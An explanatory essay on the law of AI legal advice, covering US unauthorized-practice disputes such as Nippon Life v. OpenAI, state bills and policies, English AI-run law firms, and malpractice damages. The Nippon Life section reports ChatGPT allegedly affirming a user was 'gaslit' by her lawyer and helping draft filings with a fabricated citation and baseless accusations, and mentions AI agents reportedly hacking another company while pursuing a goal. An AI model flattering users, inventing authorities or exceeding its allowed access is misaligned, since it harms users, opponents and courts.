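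In the late 1990s a Texas court held that Parsons Technology had broken the state's law against unauthorized practice of law by selling software with legal forms and instructions for using them. While the company appealed, the legislature exempted computer software that clearly states it is not a substitute for a lawyer, according to the ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. The exemption probably covers chatbots too, although legislators did not have them in mind when they wrote it.

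Lucian Pera, a Tennessee lawyer who specialises in professional ethics, wants other states to copy Texas's exemption. He also argues that AI does not commit UPL even under existing law, because it provides legal information, which anyone may give. That argument is hard to accept when a chatbot tells a tenant which boxes to tick on her own form. His case for an exemption is stronger, because companies would know what the law allows. But the Texas exemption requires only a warning, not accurate software, so it would make an eviction chatbot lawful without making it safer for the tenant.

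### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In 2019 Graciela Dela Torre claimed disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow under a policy that Nippon Life had issued to her employer. The insurer approved the claim but ended her benefits in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled. She sued with the help of lawyers and settled in January 2024. Nippon Life paid her, she gave up all further claims, and the court dismissed her case permanently.

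A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, and he reminded her that she had signed away that right. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that she allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT agreed that she had, and she then fired her lawyers and used it to write a motion to reopen the case. The National Law Review reports that one argument ChatGPT allegedly produced was that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

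The court refused to reopen the case in February 2025, but Dela Torre kept filing. Nippon Life counted 21 motions, one subpoena, and eight notices and statements in the original case, all allegedly with ChatGPT's help, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. She also began a second lawsuit, and Kalish puts the total for both at more than 60 filings. The filings included a fabricated citation and unsupported accusations against one of the insurer's lawyers.

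Nippon Life sued OpenAI rather than Dela Torre and is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI engaged in the unauthorized practice of law, induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, and helped her abuse the court process.

Illinois has two UPL statutes, and Nippon Life relied on the one that fits less well, the Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s and forbids any unlicensed "person" to practise law. It left out a 1917 statute that specifically bans corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish calls "the obvious fit". A judge could still treat OpenAI as a person under the Attorney Act, but could also dismiss the UPL claim because that Act was meant for individuals. Such a dismissal would give little indication of how a later claim under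 the 1917 statute would fare.

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the whole lawsuit in May 2026. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, and that people who misuse it to file faulty motions are responsible for those motions (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It called ChatGPT "a helpful tool" that improves access to justice. It also argued that software which predicts the next words in a text cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon Life's other claims require.

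Nippon Life replied that it had sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. It argued that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. The insurer also cited OpenAI's report on its AI agents hacking into another company. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which sounds like more than predicting words. OpenAI answers that an AI's persistence does not show that it desired the outcome.

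OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument on the broken settlement. Under Illinois law, Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. Software that scans enormous numbers of chats for abuse does not make anyone at OpenAI aware of her settlement.

Intent may matter much less to the unauthorised-practice claim than to the other two. The part of the Attorney Act that Nippon Life quotes forbids practising without a licence, whatever the reason, so even a neighbour who wants to help can break it. OpenAI could therefore lose on this claim even if it defeats the others.

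Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to "have its cake and eat it too" by praising ChatGPT's legal help while describing it as a word predictor. These positions are more compatible than Kalish suggests, since a self-help book is useful without understanding its subject. But unlike a book, ChatGPT can analyze a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer has misled her. This ability is a bigger problem for OpenAI than how the model works internally.

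Nippon Life also points out that OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to forbid using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Dela Torre's motion to reopen came long before that change. Even for later users, the ban would help OpenAI more if the software refused such requests.

An insurer is an odd plaintiff for this case. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court said that licensing protects litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Here the litigant is Dela Torre, but her opponent, Nippon Life, will get the money if it wins. Still, Nippon Life can present its legal bills as evidence of harm, whereas the law firm that sued DoNotPay lost because it could not show any harm. Nippon Life's case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish wrote about it.

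### New York's chatbot bill

In its original form, New York Senate Bill S7263 would have made the owner or operator of a chatbot liable for any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice of law, or of many other professions, if a person gave it. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that anyone harmed could have sued for their actual losses, and recovered legal fees if the violation was wilful.

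Under the bill, a company could not escape liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. Texas takes the opposite approach, but the rule is consistent with how New York treats human advisers. An unlicensed person there who advises someone on their case breaks the law even if they admit to not being a lawyer. The bill's supporters also worry that people will trust a chatbot that talks like a professional, and small print may not change that.

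Under the bill, a chatbot's owner would have broken the law even if the chatbot gave the tenant correct advice, but the tenant would have had no losses to sue over. She could have sued if it gave her the wrong deadline and she lost her home. Her landlord might also have sued if a chatbot had helped her file a hopeless defence that cost him money to fight, much as Nippon Life is doing in Illinois.

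The law firm Perkins Coie doubts that the bill would stop much unlicensed practice. It expects companies to respond by filtering or abandoning legal chatbots, because nobody can be sure what "substantive" means. That seems likely, and some of the people harmed would have no other help. The bill also exempted developers that only license their technology to others. If a legal aid group built a tenant chatbot on an OpenAI model, the group could be liable, but OpenAI, which could far better afford it, would not be.

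The bill has stalled twice. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it reached the last stage before a Senate vote in May 2025 but went to the Rules Committee that June. In 2026 it reached that stage again, senators amended it on 26 May, and it went back to the Rules Committee on 5 June. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), defines the professions it covers by listing the articles of law that govern their licences. The Assembly's version had reached third reading on 1 June. The two-year session runs until the end of 2026, so supporters will probably have to start again.

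Other states have mostly been concerned with therapy. The law firm Dechert compared their measures in April 2026:

| State | What the measure restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, Illinois, Tennessee | AI that provides mental or behavioural health services | Enacted |
| Vermont, New Jersey, Washington, Colorado | AI that claims mental health credentials, with private remedies under consumer law | Pending |
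| New Hampshire | AI that provides any service requiring a professional licence, with no private right to sue | Pending |
| Virginia | Chatbot answers that would be unlicensed practice in many professions, including law, with a private right to sue | Shelved in committee |

None of the three enacted laws covers legal advice. Legislators may find it easier to start with therapy because the possible harm is so serious. Even the New York bill's sponsors relied on a warning from psychologists that chatbots posing as therapists could drive vulnerable people to hurt themselves or others.

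### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

Colorado has taken the opposite approach without changing its law. In September 2025 the Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces the state's rules on the unauthorized practice of law, published a non-prosecution policy stating when it will generally not pursue complaints. Jessica Yates, who heads the office, told the ABA Journal that the policy "really is designed to help the individual who is representing themselves", for example in a dispute with a landlord.

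A company that built a tool to help Colorado tenants answer eviction claims would need a licensed lawyer to supervise the work, or to serve as a compliance officer who enforces quality checks on the advice. The company would have to state clearly that it is not a lawyer or a law firm, and disclose what it does with users' information. Each tenant would have to acknowledge that she was not getting advice from a licensed lawyer, and agree to the privacy policy.

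The company could also lose the benefit of the policy through its own conduct. To keep it, the company must not claim that its service equals a lawyer's, as DoNotPay did, or guarantee a result. It must refund customers for work it has not done, and take reasonable steps to prevent invented cases and warn users about them. It must not knowingly let people use the tool to abuse the legal system. If a tenant loses legal rights because of the tool, the regulator may act unless the company took reasonable steps to warn her of that risk.

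The policy does not cover matters that could lead to adult imprisonment or juvenile detention, that may involve a child's safety, or that could end someone's custody or parental rights. It expressly covers evictions. This is a generous choice, given how much a tenant can lose, but many people facing eviction need help and have no lawyer.

An ordinary chatbot would have trouble meeting these conditions. People ask ChatGPT about criminal charges and custody as well as rent, and its developer would need a lawyer responsible for the quality of its legal answers. Bednarz and colleagues think regulators should favour tools built for legal problems over general chatbots. This makes sense as a way to encourage better tools, but it has the same gap as the NCSC's registration proposal. Colorado may not prosecute the developer of a chatbot that falls outside the policy, since UPL enforcement is infrequent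 everywhere.

The policy also gives much weaker protection than the Texas exemption. It "does not have the force of law", and the regulator calls it a pilot that will last no more than three years, so it should end by September 2028 unless the regulator renews it. The regulator can change it sooner. A company cannot use it as a defence if a customer sues, and it does not bind other enforcement bodies or the regulator's successor. IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, accepts in *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety* that a permanent rule would give developers more certainty, but notes that adopting one could take years.

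A company that spends two years building an eviction tool could therefore lose its protection soon after the launch, which is a real weakness for anyone deciding whether to invest. The company could also lose protection when a customer complains of serious harm, which is when it would most want to be protected. That limit is sensible, because a policy that protected a company after it had recklessly caused a tenant to lose her home would be hard to defend.

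Colorado was the first state to adopt such a policy, and it may still be the only one. IAALS and Duke University's law school spent two years consulting more than 250 people, including regulators, lawyers and entrepreneurs, before publishing their toolkit for other states in September 2026. The toolkit's only full example is Colorado's policy, which suggests that no other state had yet produced one.

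Other states may also find it harder than Colorado, which enforces its UPL rules only through civil proceedings. The vast majority of US jurisdictions treat unauthorized practice as both a civil and a criminal matter, so a promise from the bar regulator there would offer little protection unless criminal prosecutors made it too. Bednarz and colleagues acknowledge that if 50 states each adopted different conditions, a company might face a new patchwork of rules in place of the old one.

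### The free-speech argument

A court could make these policies less important by deciding that the US Constitution protects legal advice. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to help New Yorkers answer debt claims. Its lawyer, Robert McNamara, argued that "legal advice is advice" and that the government cannot make it illegal to give people advice, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represents Upsolve.

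Upsolve's case was about as sympathetic as such a case can be. Its volunteers would give people free help with a one-page state form with 24 checkboxes, using a training guide that outside experts had reviewed. They would not draft pleadings or appear in court. New York had designed the form for people without lawyers, but filling it in requires understanding defences such as "unconscionability" and "laches" (waiting too long to bring a claim). Both sides agreed that the volunteers would break New York's UPL laws.

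New York argued that those laws regulate conduct, because an adviser applies legal knowledge to a client's facts before saying anything. The Second Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers the state, rejected this argument. A volunteer who worked out the right answer but kept it to himself would break no law, so the court concluded that New York was restricting what he could say to the client.

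Upsolve still lost its protection, because the court decided that the restriction was content neutral. A law that restricts speech because of its topic or message usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to advance an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The court reasoned that New York's rules apply equally to people who advise creditors and people who advise debtors, and leave everyone free to discuss the law in general.

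One can fairly object that the rules depend on topic, since the volunteers could freely advise the same person about her diet or marriage. The court answered that the rules depend on the purpose of the speech, which is to advise a particular client, and not on the view it expresses. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a state considerable power over what one person may tell another.

The appeals court sent the case back to be decided under the easier test, and Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed it on 5 March 2026. He found that New York has a substantial interest in protecting people from incompetent or unethical representation and that its rules are narrow enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026). Upsolve's lawyers object in McNamara and Sanz (2026), *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners*, that he did not require the state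 to produce any evidence. They point out that appeals courts in other parts of the country have required it for similar licensing rules.

The most important question in the case could be whether New York must prove that Upsolve's volunteers would harm people or only explain why unlicensed advice could be harmful. Proving harm might be difficult, because most enforcement officials in the 2013 survey could not recall a recent serious injury. If the state only has to explain the risk, it will probably win.

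The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's case on 30 March 2026, which does not mean that it agreed with the result. Upsolve's lawyers had told the justices that the dispute over the original court order was probably moot, because Judge Kaplan had since dismissed the whole case. A day later, in Chiles v. Salazar, the Court voted 8 to 1 to reverse a lower court that had upheld Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors by licensed counsellors (NAAG, *Supreme Court Report, Volume 33, Issue 10*, 2026). Upsolve can cite this as a sign that professional advice deserves strong protection. But the ruling may help Upsolve less than it seems to, because Colorado was restricting what licensed counsellors could say to their clients, whereas New York restricts who may advise a client at all.

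Upsolve has appealed again, and the Second Circuit must now consider whether the state needs evidence of harm, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve. In the earlier appeal, the civil rights group NAACP backed Upsolve, while legal aid organisations and some experts on access to justice backed the state, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*.

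A win for Upsolve would be of limited help to AI companies. Upsolve's volunteers undoubtedly have a right to speak, while a chatbot's developer would first have to persuade a court that the software's answers count as somebody's speech. The volunteers also promise to keep their advice within a reviewed guide, while a general chatbot will answer almost any question. The Second Circuit expressly left open whether the same protection covers drafting court papers. Even if the court eventually allows a chatbot to advise a New York tenant on which defences to raise, the state might still forbid the chatbot to draft her court papers.

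## Law firms licensed to deliver their services through AI

In England and Wales, a company can avoid most of this uncertainty by becoming a law firm and having AI do much of the work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised the first such firm, Garfield.Law, in May 2025, and a few others have followed. Each firm holds the licence, and people are accountable for what its software does. Crispin Passmore, who once led the regulator's reform programme, told Legal IT Insider (*Garfield.Law*) that the SRA "cannot authorise AI to deliver legal advice under the current legislation".

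### Garfield and the £2 letter

Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, got the idea from his brother-in-law, a plumber whose customers sometimes didn't pay. The loser of an English lawsuit generally pays the winner's legal costs, but not in small claims, so a lawyer can easily cost more than the debt. Young said in the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law* that estimates of small debts left uncollected in England each year range from £6 billion to more than £23 billion.

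A user uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether it is too late to sue and whether the debtor seems able to pay, and advises whether there is a claim. It offers a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter threatening court action for £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. If the debtor replies, Garfield drafts a response. If the debtor still doesn't pay, it can file the claim through a direct data link to the court, ask for a default judgment or answer a defence, and prepare the papers for trial.

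Young and his co-founder Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, built Garfield as a rule-based program that follows the court's procedure and has overall control, with a language model working within it. This design suits small debt claims because they depend mostly on facts and procedure, and each stage has a limited number of outcomes. For example, a debtor who receives a claim can pay, admit the debt, defend the case or ignore the claim.

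The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) took eight months to approve Garfield. Under the terms the SRA announced, the firm takes a step only when the client has approved it. The software cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must also carry the same minimum insurance as other law firms, and it had to satisfy the SRA that it could check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest.

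The ban on case law probably doesn't limit Garfield much, since most small debt claims depend on whether somebody did the work and whether the customer paid. The named solicitor matters more, because Young is the firm's compliance officer and answers to the regulator and the courts. A client whose claim goes wrong can sue an insured firm, unlike someone who relied on ChatGPT.

When a Law Gazette columnist asked Garfield's chat assistant why it had become a lawyer, it replied that it was not one and could not give legal advice, and it recommended a solicitor. The assistant is not a lawyer, but denying that it can give legal advice and sending the user to a solicitor fit badly with a service that tells users whether they have a claim.

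### The first win at trial

Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, said that a hospitality business owed her £7,000. She used Garfield for all the legal work before the trial, including the first letter, the claim, four witness statements and the reply to a counterclaim, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. She decided not to argue the case herself, so Young asked a chambers to suggest barristers. She chose Dominic Li, and Garfield hired him.

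The three-hour hearing took place at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May 2026. The judge took time to consider, then awarded Taquidir the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. In June, Garfield announced this as the first trial anywhere won with the support of a regulated AI lawyer.

The court has not published its judgment, so it is hard to tell how much the AI-drafted documents contributed to the win. The dispute was about what the two sides had agreed orally, and Li cross-examined the witnesses. According to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first*, he called the documents "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial" but described arguing the case as "a fundamentally human exercise".

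*AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reported that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial. This is hard to reconcile with Young's statement two months earlier, in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), that a lawyer checks every document created by a language model before Garfield issues it.

Taquidir paid about £400. If that included Li's fee, Li worked for very little, and Garfield could not count on finding barristers at that price for every trial. If it did not, the case cost more than the headlines indicated. Even so, Young is probably right that Taquidir would not have sued without Garfield, because she could not afford to pay lawyers in the usual way.

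By June 2026 users had started more than 600 claims, and Garfield said it had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000, or roughly £830 per claim started. These figures do not show how often users win, because a resolved claim may have ended in a compromise and some claims were presumably still open. Young says the company can track the quality of its results mathematically, but it does not seem to have published an error rate.

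### LawFairy's fixed rules

In February 2026, the SRA authorised LawFairy, which calls itself a "technology-only" law firm. The firm covers more than 70 routes to a UK visa, settlement or citizenship. For £149, it tells a person which routes they qualify for and why.

LawFairy's founder, Raj Panasar, is a former corporate lawyer who learnt to code and left his firm in 2021 to build the system. He wrote the immigration rules into the software as a series of decisions. If a visa requires a certain salary, the program compares the applicant's salary with that figure and moves to the next requirement. The same facts always give the same result, whereas a language model can give two people with identical facts different answers. The software also records which rule led to the result. LawFairy uses generative AI only for the part of the service that users see, and the fixed rules decide the legal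 outcome (LawFairy, 2026).

With this method, LawFairy cannot invent a rule as a language model can, and Panasar can edit the relevant rule directly when the law changes. The language models in Vals AI's immigration test did very badly on recent rules.

But if Panasar encodes a rule wrongly, everyone whose case depends on it gets the same wrong answer until somebody notices. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, also told Thomas that software built on fixed rules may miss facts that trigger an exception the rules leave out. LawFairy says it flags matters of judgement for a human, such as whether an applicant is believable, but this works only for difficulties its designers foresaw.

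According to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, Panasar says that LawFairy needs no ongoing supervision because he and others, including immigration lawyers, tested it thousands of times. Humans therefore check the rules in advance but not each answer. LawFairy Services Limited, the authorised firm, is responsible for the regulated service, while a separate company without SRA authorisation, LawFairy Limited, develops the technology. Lund doubts that existing complaints systems are ready for a dispute in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement.

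*First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes the first completed consumer case. A Swiss man, identified only as Tony, discovered after months of expense that his immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy identified the right one and put him in touch with a solicitor the same day. She found further problems, corrected the application and obtained the visa in September 2026.

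The case reflects well on the software, which cost £149 and identified the right category after a human adviser had chosen the wrong one. But the solicitor found problems that still needed resolving after the software had been used, and Tony had to pay her separately. LawFairy does not plan to offer this kind of advice itself and refers people to a panel of 12 law firms and a few individual solicitors.

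### Conclusive Legal keeps a solicitor on every document

Conclusive Legal, which launched on 24 November 2026, uses AI more like a junior lawyer, to write first drafts. A solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. Founder Jessica Fitzgerald told Legal Futures that the solicitors' most valuable contribution is strategy (*AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026).

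The firm takes larger and more complicated cases than Garfield and charges more. Its cheapest letter before court action, which includes a half-hour call, costs £795, or 106 times the price of Garfield's. A typical mid-sized case that goes to trial would cost £12,265, plus the barrister, the court fee and other expenses. A business with a large unpaid bill may find this good value, but the service is far from the free lawyer Vinod Khosla has in mind.

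Fitzgerald says the AI found 151 of 152 problems planted in a document. That is an impressive result, but it comes from one test and does not show how many harmless clauses the AI also flagged. She also says there is "no room" for invented material because the AI can use only trusted sources. That claim is too strong because a model can still misread a genuine source, which is one reason her solicitors' checks are worth paying for.

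Other new firms also keep lawyers involved in the work. *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) compares several that serve businesses and investors. At Norm Law, an AI agent does an assignment first, a senior associate reviews the result, and a partner is responsible for the deal. Simon Leaf of Three Points Law, which advises technology companies, estimates that AI gets his lawyers 65% to 75% of the way to a finished piece of work.

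### English companies without a licence

Much of what Garfield sells does not require a licence, but Garfield needs authorisation because it also conducts litigation. Any company in England and Wales may send a polite reminder about a debt or advise someone on whether to sue, because neither is a reserved legal activity. Immigration advice is an exception to this freedom, since the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 allows only qualified people to give it.

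The UK government seems comfortable with unregulated providers. On 4 December, Rose (2026) reported in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* that the government, responding to a parliamentary committee, had given four examples of companies that use AI to improve access to justice. Three of them are unregulated. Amicable helps couples divorce, Valla helps people with problems at work, and Contend has an AI assistant that explains users' rights and options and helps them prepare legal documents. The fourth company, LawFairy, is regulated.

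An unregulated service may be just as good for a simple question. But no legal regulator examines the company before it opens, no named solicitor has to answer to the SRA for its advice, and the company does not have to carry a law firm's insurance. A customer who loses a good claim because of bad advice could therefore win a lawsuit against the company and find that it cannot pay.

A customer may not realise any of this, because a regulated and an unregulated website can look much the same and answer the same question. Amicable is now setting up a regulated law firm, so some customers may soon be able to choose between regulated and unregulated services within one business.

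### What Arizona and Utah have allowed

No American state seems to have approved anything quite like Garfield. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, told Garfield's founders that she knew of no US jurisdiction ready to do so. Arizona and Utah have come closest, each by relaxing different rules.

Arizona's alternative business structure (ABS) licence lets outsiders own law firms but does not let software practise law. The accounting firm KPMG used the licence to open KPMG Law US, which combines AI with legal services for business clients, according to LawSites' *KPMG Becomes First of Big Four to Practice Law in U.S* (2025). A technology company can use the same licence to raise money from investors and employ lawyers to take responsibility for its work.

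Arizona requires each firm to have a compliance lawyer. According to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Alternative Business Structure Application of Casium Legal, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing committee recommended a licence for Casium Legal in June 2026 on condition that this lawyer audit the firm's policies and procedures twice a year and keep written reports. In February the court refused to renew the licence of LegalSifter Law, which had not met the renewal requirements.

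Arizona has had trouble making the scheme serve its own residents. Since March 2026, ABS firms have had to provide legal services themselves, not just refer people to other lawyers, and do some of their business with people in Arizona, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). There seem to be no public figures for complaints about AI services in particular, so the accusations against ABS firms in general are little evidence of whether the AI ones are safe.

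Utah's regulatory sandbox, which opened in 2020, could go further and authorise services with little or no lawyer involvement, the category a true AI lawyer would belong to. It authorised only one such service, which never launched and later withdrew. A draft report in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) names three other participants with software-based services and some lawyer involvement. 1Law covers personal injury and other areas, Superlegal reviews contracts, and Rasa Legal, which has since left the sandbox, helps people clear their criminal records.

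The draft says that the sandbox was "ahead of its time" because no suitable language model was publicly available when it opened. By the time there was one, people were using chatbots directly and companies had found other ways to operate. SixFifty, a legal technology company, applied to the sandbox early on but now works outside it, relying on a disclaimer that its service is not legal advice.

Utah's legal sandbox has drawn few complaints, but the figures cover every organisation in it, including many whose lawyers did the work. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah’s Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports 76,216 services by January 2024. Stanford researchers had found 20 complaints by April 2025, or at most about one for every 3,800 services.

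The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three kinds of harm. One is failing to exercise a legal right "through ignorance or bad advice", which the person harmed may never notice. The working group accepts that the complaint data are limited, and it could not compare them with complaints about ordinary lawyers because nobody collects those in the same way.

The sandbox's pilot ends in 2027. The working group would exempt legal software from Utah's rules on unauthorized practice if it warns users that it is not a lawyer, that it can make mistakes and that what they type is not confidential. The group had not decided whether to also require a lawyer's involvement. It thinks software may one day provide legal services autonomously, and that someone might then seek a licence for it. But it does not want to keep the sandbox open just to wait for that.

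### Who buys, and who still checks

The companies have mostly chosen work in which the rules are written down and the customer can supply the relevant facts or documents.

| Provider | Work | Main customers | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield | Debts up to £10,000 | Businesses, from sole traders to large companies | Check AI-written documents, argue at trial |
| LawFairy | Visa and citizenship eligibility | Individuals, immigration advisers, law firms | Write and test the rules, take referred cases |
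| Conclusive Legal | Civil and commercial disputes | Businesses and individuals | Check everything, advise on strategy |
| Superlegal, Utah | Contract review | Businesses | Share the work with AI |

Debt and contracts are similar to the parking tickets DoNotPay started with, although more money is at stake. Visas are a riskier choice, because a mistake can make someone lose the right to live in the country. LawFairy handles this risk partly by doing only the first assessment.

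Garfield works for creditors, most of them businesses, while the Americans who lose debt cases by default are the people being sued. Law firms have told Young that Garfield would let them bring more small debt claims without hiring staff. He argues that defendants also benefit because they receive properly prepared claims. That is true for defendants who read and answer the claim, but if a defendant doesn't answer, Garfield applies for default judgment.

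None of these services would defend the tenant against eviction. Garfield might eventually help an English tenant whose landlord will not make repairs, since Young has named small housing disrepair claims as a possible next step. He expects that people with larger cases will still want human lawyers.

It is less clear how long lawyers will keep checking Garfield's work. Six hundred claims in just over a year is about 11 a week, few enough for a small team to read every document. Young planned from the start to check only a sample once he was confident in the results. In April 2026 he said that lawyers rarely had to change anything, and that the human check might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

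He may be right, since a tired solicitor can introduce a mistake into a correct letter. But he also has a commercial reason to want fewer checks, because the £2 that Garfield charges for a reminder would pay for only one minute of a solicitor's time if that time cost £120 an hour.

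## Who pays when AI legal advice is wrong

A client can sue an insured firm such as Garfield over a missed deadline but, as with any law firm, must prove that the mistake made a difference before recovering any money.

### What a client has to prove

Suppose the landlord illegally locks the tenant out, giving her a $30,000 claim against him. Her lawyer files it a day after the deadline, the court dismisses it, and she sues the lawyer for malpractice. According to the Kansas case *Power Control Devices, Inc. v. Lerner*, she must prove that the lawyer owed her a duty to use ordinary skill and knowledge, that he breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered an actual loss.

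The lawyer owes the client a duty because the lawyer agreed to act for her, and missing a filing deadline clearly breaches it. Causation and loss are much harder to prove, because the client lost nothing from the mistake if the landlord would have won anyway.

American courts usually resolve this with a "case within a case". The judge or jury hears the original dispute with her former lawyer in the landlord's place, so a lawyer who was preparing to argue that the lockout was illegal may now have to argue that it was lawful. She has the same burden of proof she would have had against the landlord. The court may consider whether the lawyer's misconduct made her case harder to prove, according to a legal treatise quoted in the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Environmental Network Corp. v. Goodman Weiss Miller, L.L.P.* (2008).

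Recovery for legal malpractice is generally all or nothing. In *Daugert v. Pappas* (Washington Supreme Court, 1985), a property developer had lost a contract dispute in the state's court of appeals, and its lawyer filed the petition for further appeal a day late. The jury in the malpractice trial put the lost chance of success at 20%, and the trial court awarded 20% of the developer's losses, about $66,000. The Supreme Court reversed the award, holding that the lawyer owes the whole loss if the client shows it would probably have won the appeal, and nothing otherwise.

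Two years earlier the same court had let a jury consider the case of a cancer patient whose chance of survival fell from 39% to 25% after a late diagnosis. The court distinguished the two situations because a dead patient cannot get the chance back, while judges can still decide a missed appeal as part of the malpractice case. This reasoning is fairly convincing for appeals, which judges decide from a written record, but less so for trials, where witnesses may have forgotten what happened or moved away.

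### What the lost claim is worth in England

English courts normally value a lost claim by its chance of success, without holding a trial within a trial. In *Mount v Baker Austin*, the Court of Appeal required the client to show only that the lost claim had "a real and substantial rather than merely a negligible prospect of success". The court then estimates that prospect and awards the same share of the claim's value. Litigation Letter's *Lost chance* reports a 2004 decision in which the court rejected an all-or-nothing approach when solicitors let a claim lapse, and counted the chance of a favourable settlement as well as a win at trial.

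A 2014 case shows how the estimate works. The law firm Mishcon de Reya was late filing a cross-appeal for a former JP Morgan salesman who was claiming discrimination. The judge gave the cross-appeal a 50% chance of success and the underlying claim a 33% chance if the cross-appeal succeeded, and multiplied them to get about 16%. She raised this to 18% because JP Morgan might have become more willing to settle, according to Wright Hassall's *Damages in loss of chance claims against solicitors*. The salesman received 18% of £357,574.86, or just over £66,000 with interest, whereas under Washington's rule he would have received nothing.

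For the tenant's claim, worth 30,000 in dollars or pounds, the two approaches give these results:

| Chance that the lost claim would have won | Typical US court | English court |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30,000 | 18,000 |
| 40% | 0 | 12,000 |
| 20% | 0 | 6,000 |

An American jury would normally decide whether she should have won her claim, without putting a percentage on it. A lawyer who tells her beforehand that she has a 60% chance is only predicting what the jury will decide.

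The American rule is not necessarily cheaper for lawyers. Suppose lawyers miss the filing deadline for ten clients whose claims had a 60% chance of success and ten whose claims had a 40% chance. If the lawyers had filed on time, about ten of the twenty clients would have won, for a total of 300,000. Courts in both countries would award that total, but the American courts would give all of it to the ten clients with the better claims. If most of the lost claims were unlikely to succeed, the American rule would cost lawyers much less.

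### Exceptions to both rules

In an earlier Ohio case, lawyers had allegedly failed to explain the consequences of a client's plea bargains and settlements. The Supreme Court of Ohio did not require proof that the client would have won, since the bad advice might have caused losses either way. In 2008, the court was stricter with a group of companies that said their lawyers had pushed them into a settlement. It overturned their entire $2.4 million jury award because they had not shown that a trial would have left them better off.

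Wyoming's Supreme Court has refused to compensate for a lost chance but has not ruled out doing so where statistics on the odds exist, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Loss of Chance Doctrine May Apply to Legal Malpractice* (2010). Few legal disputes have such statistics. Evictions might be an exception one day, because courts decide so many of them and the defences are often the same.

The English rule is less generous when the outcome depends on the client's own behaviour. In *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that a client must prove, on the balance of probabilities, what he would have done with good advice, and that courts should treat only other people's decisions as a matter of chance. Mr Perry, a retired miner with an industrial hand injury, said that his solicitors had failed to advise him about extra compensation for help with tasks such as gardening.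 The trial judge found that he could do those tasks without help, so he could not have made an honest claim, and he received nothing. The tenant would also get nothing in England if she would probably have dropped her claim anyway, even if it had a 60% chance of success.

An English award can also shrink quickly when several uncertainties combine. If she had a 60% chance of winning and the landlord had an 80% chance of being able to pay, the combined chance is 48%, and her £18,000 falls to £14,400. American states differ on whether a client's award depends on what she could have collected. In New Mexico the question is unsettled, according to the state Supreme Court's guidance on jury instructions.

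### The terms a chatbot's user accepts

Now suppose the tenant has no lawyer and asks a chatbot how long she has to sue. It gives her a deadline that is a month too late, she relies on it, and she loses the same $30,000 claim. Her first problem is the contract she accepted when she started using the service.

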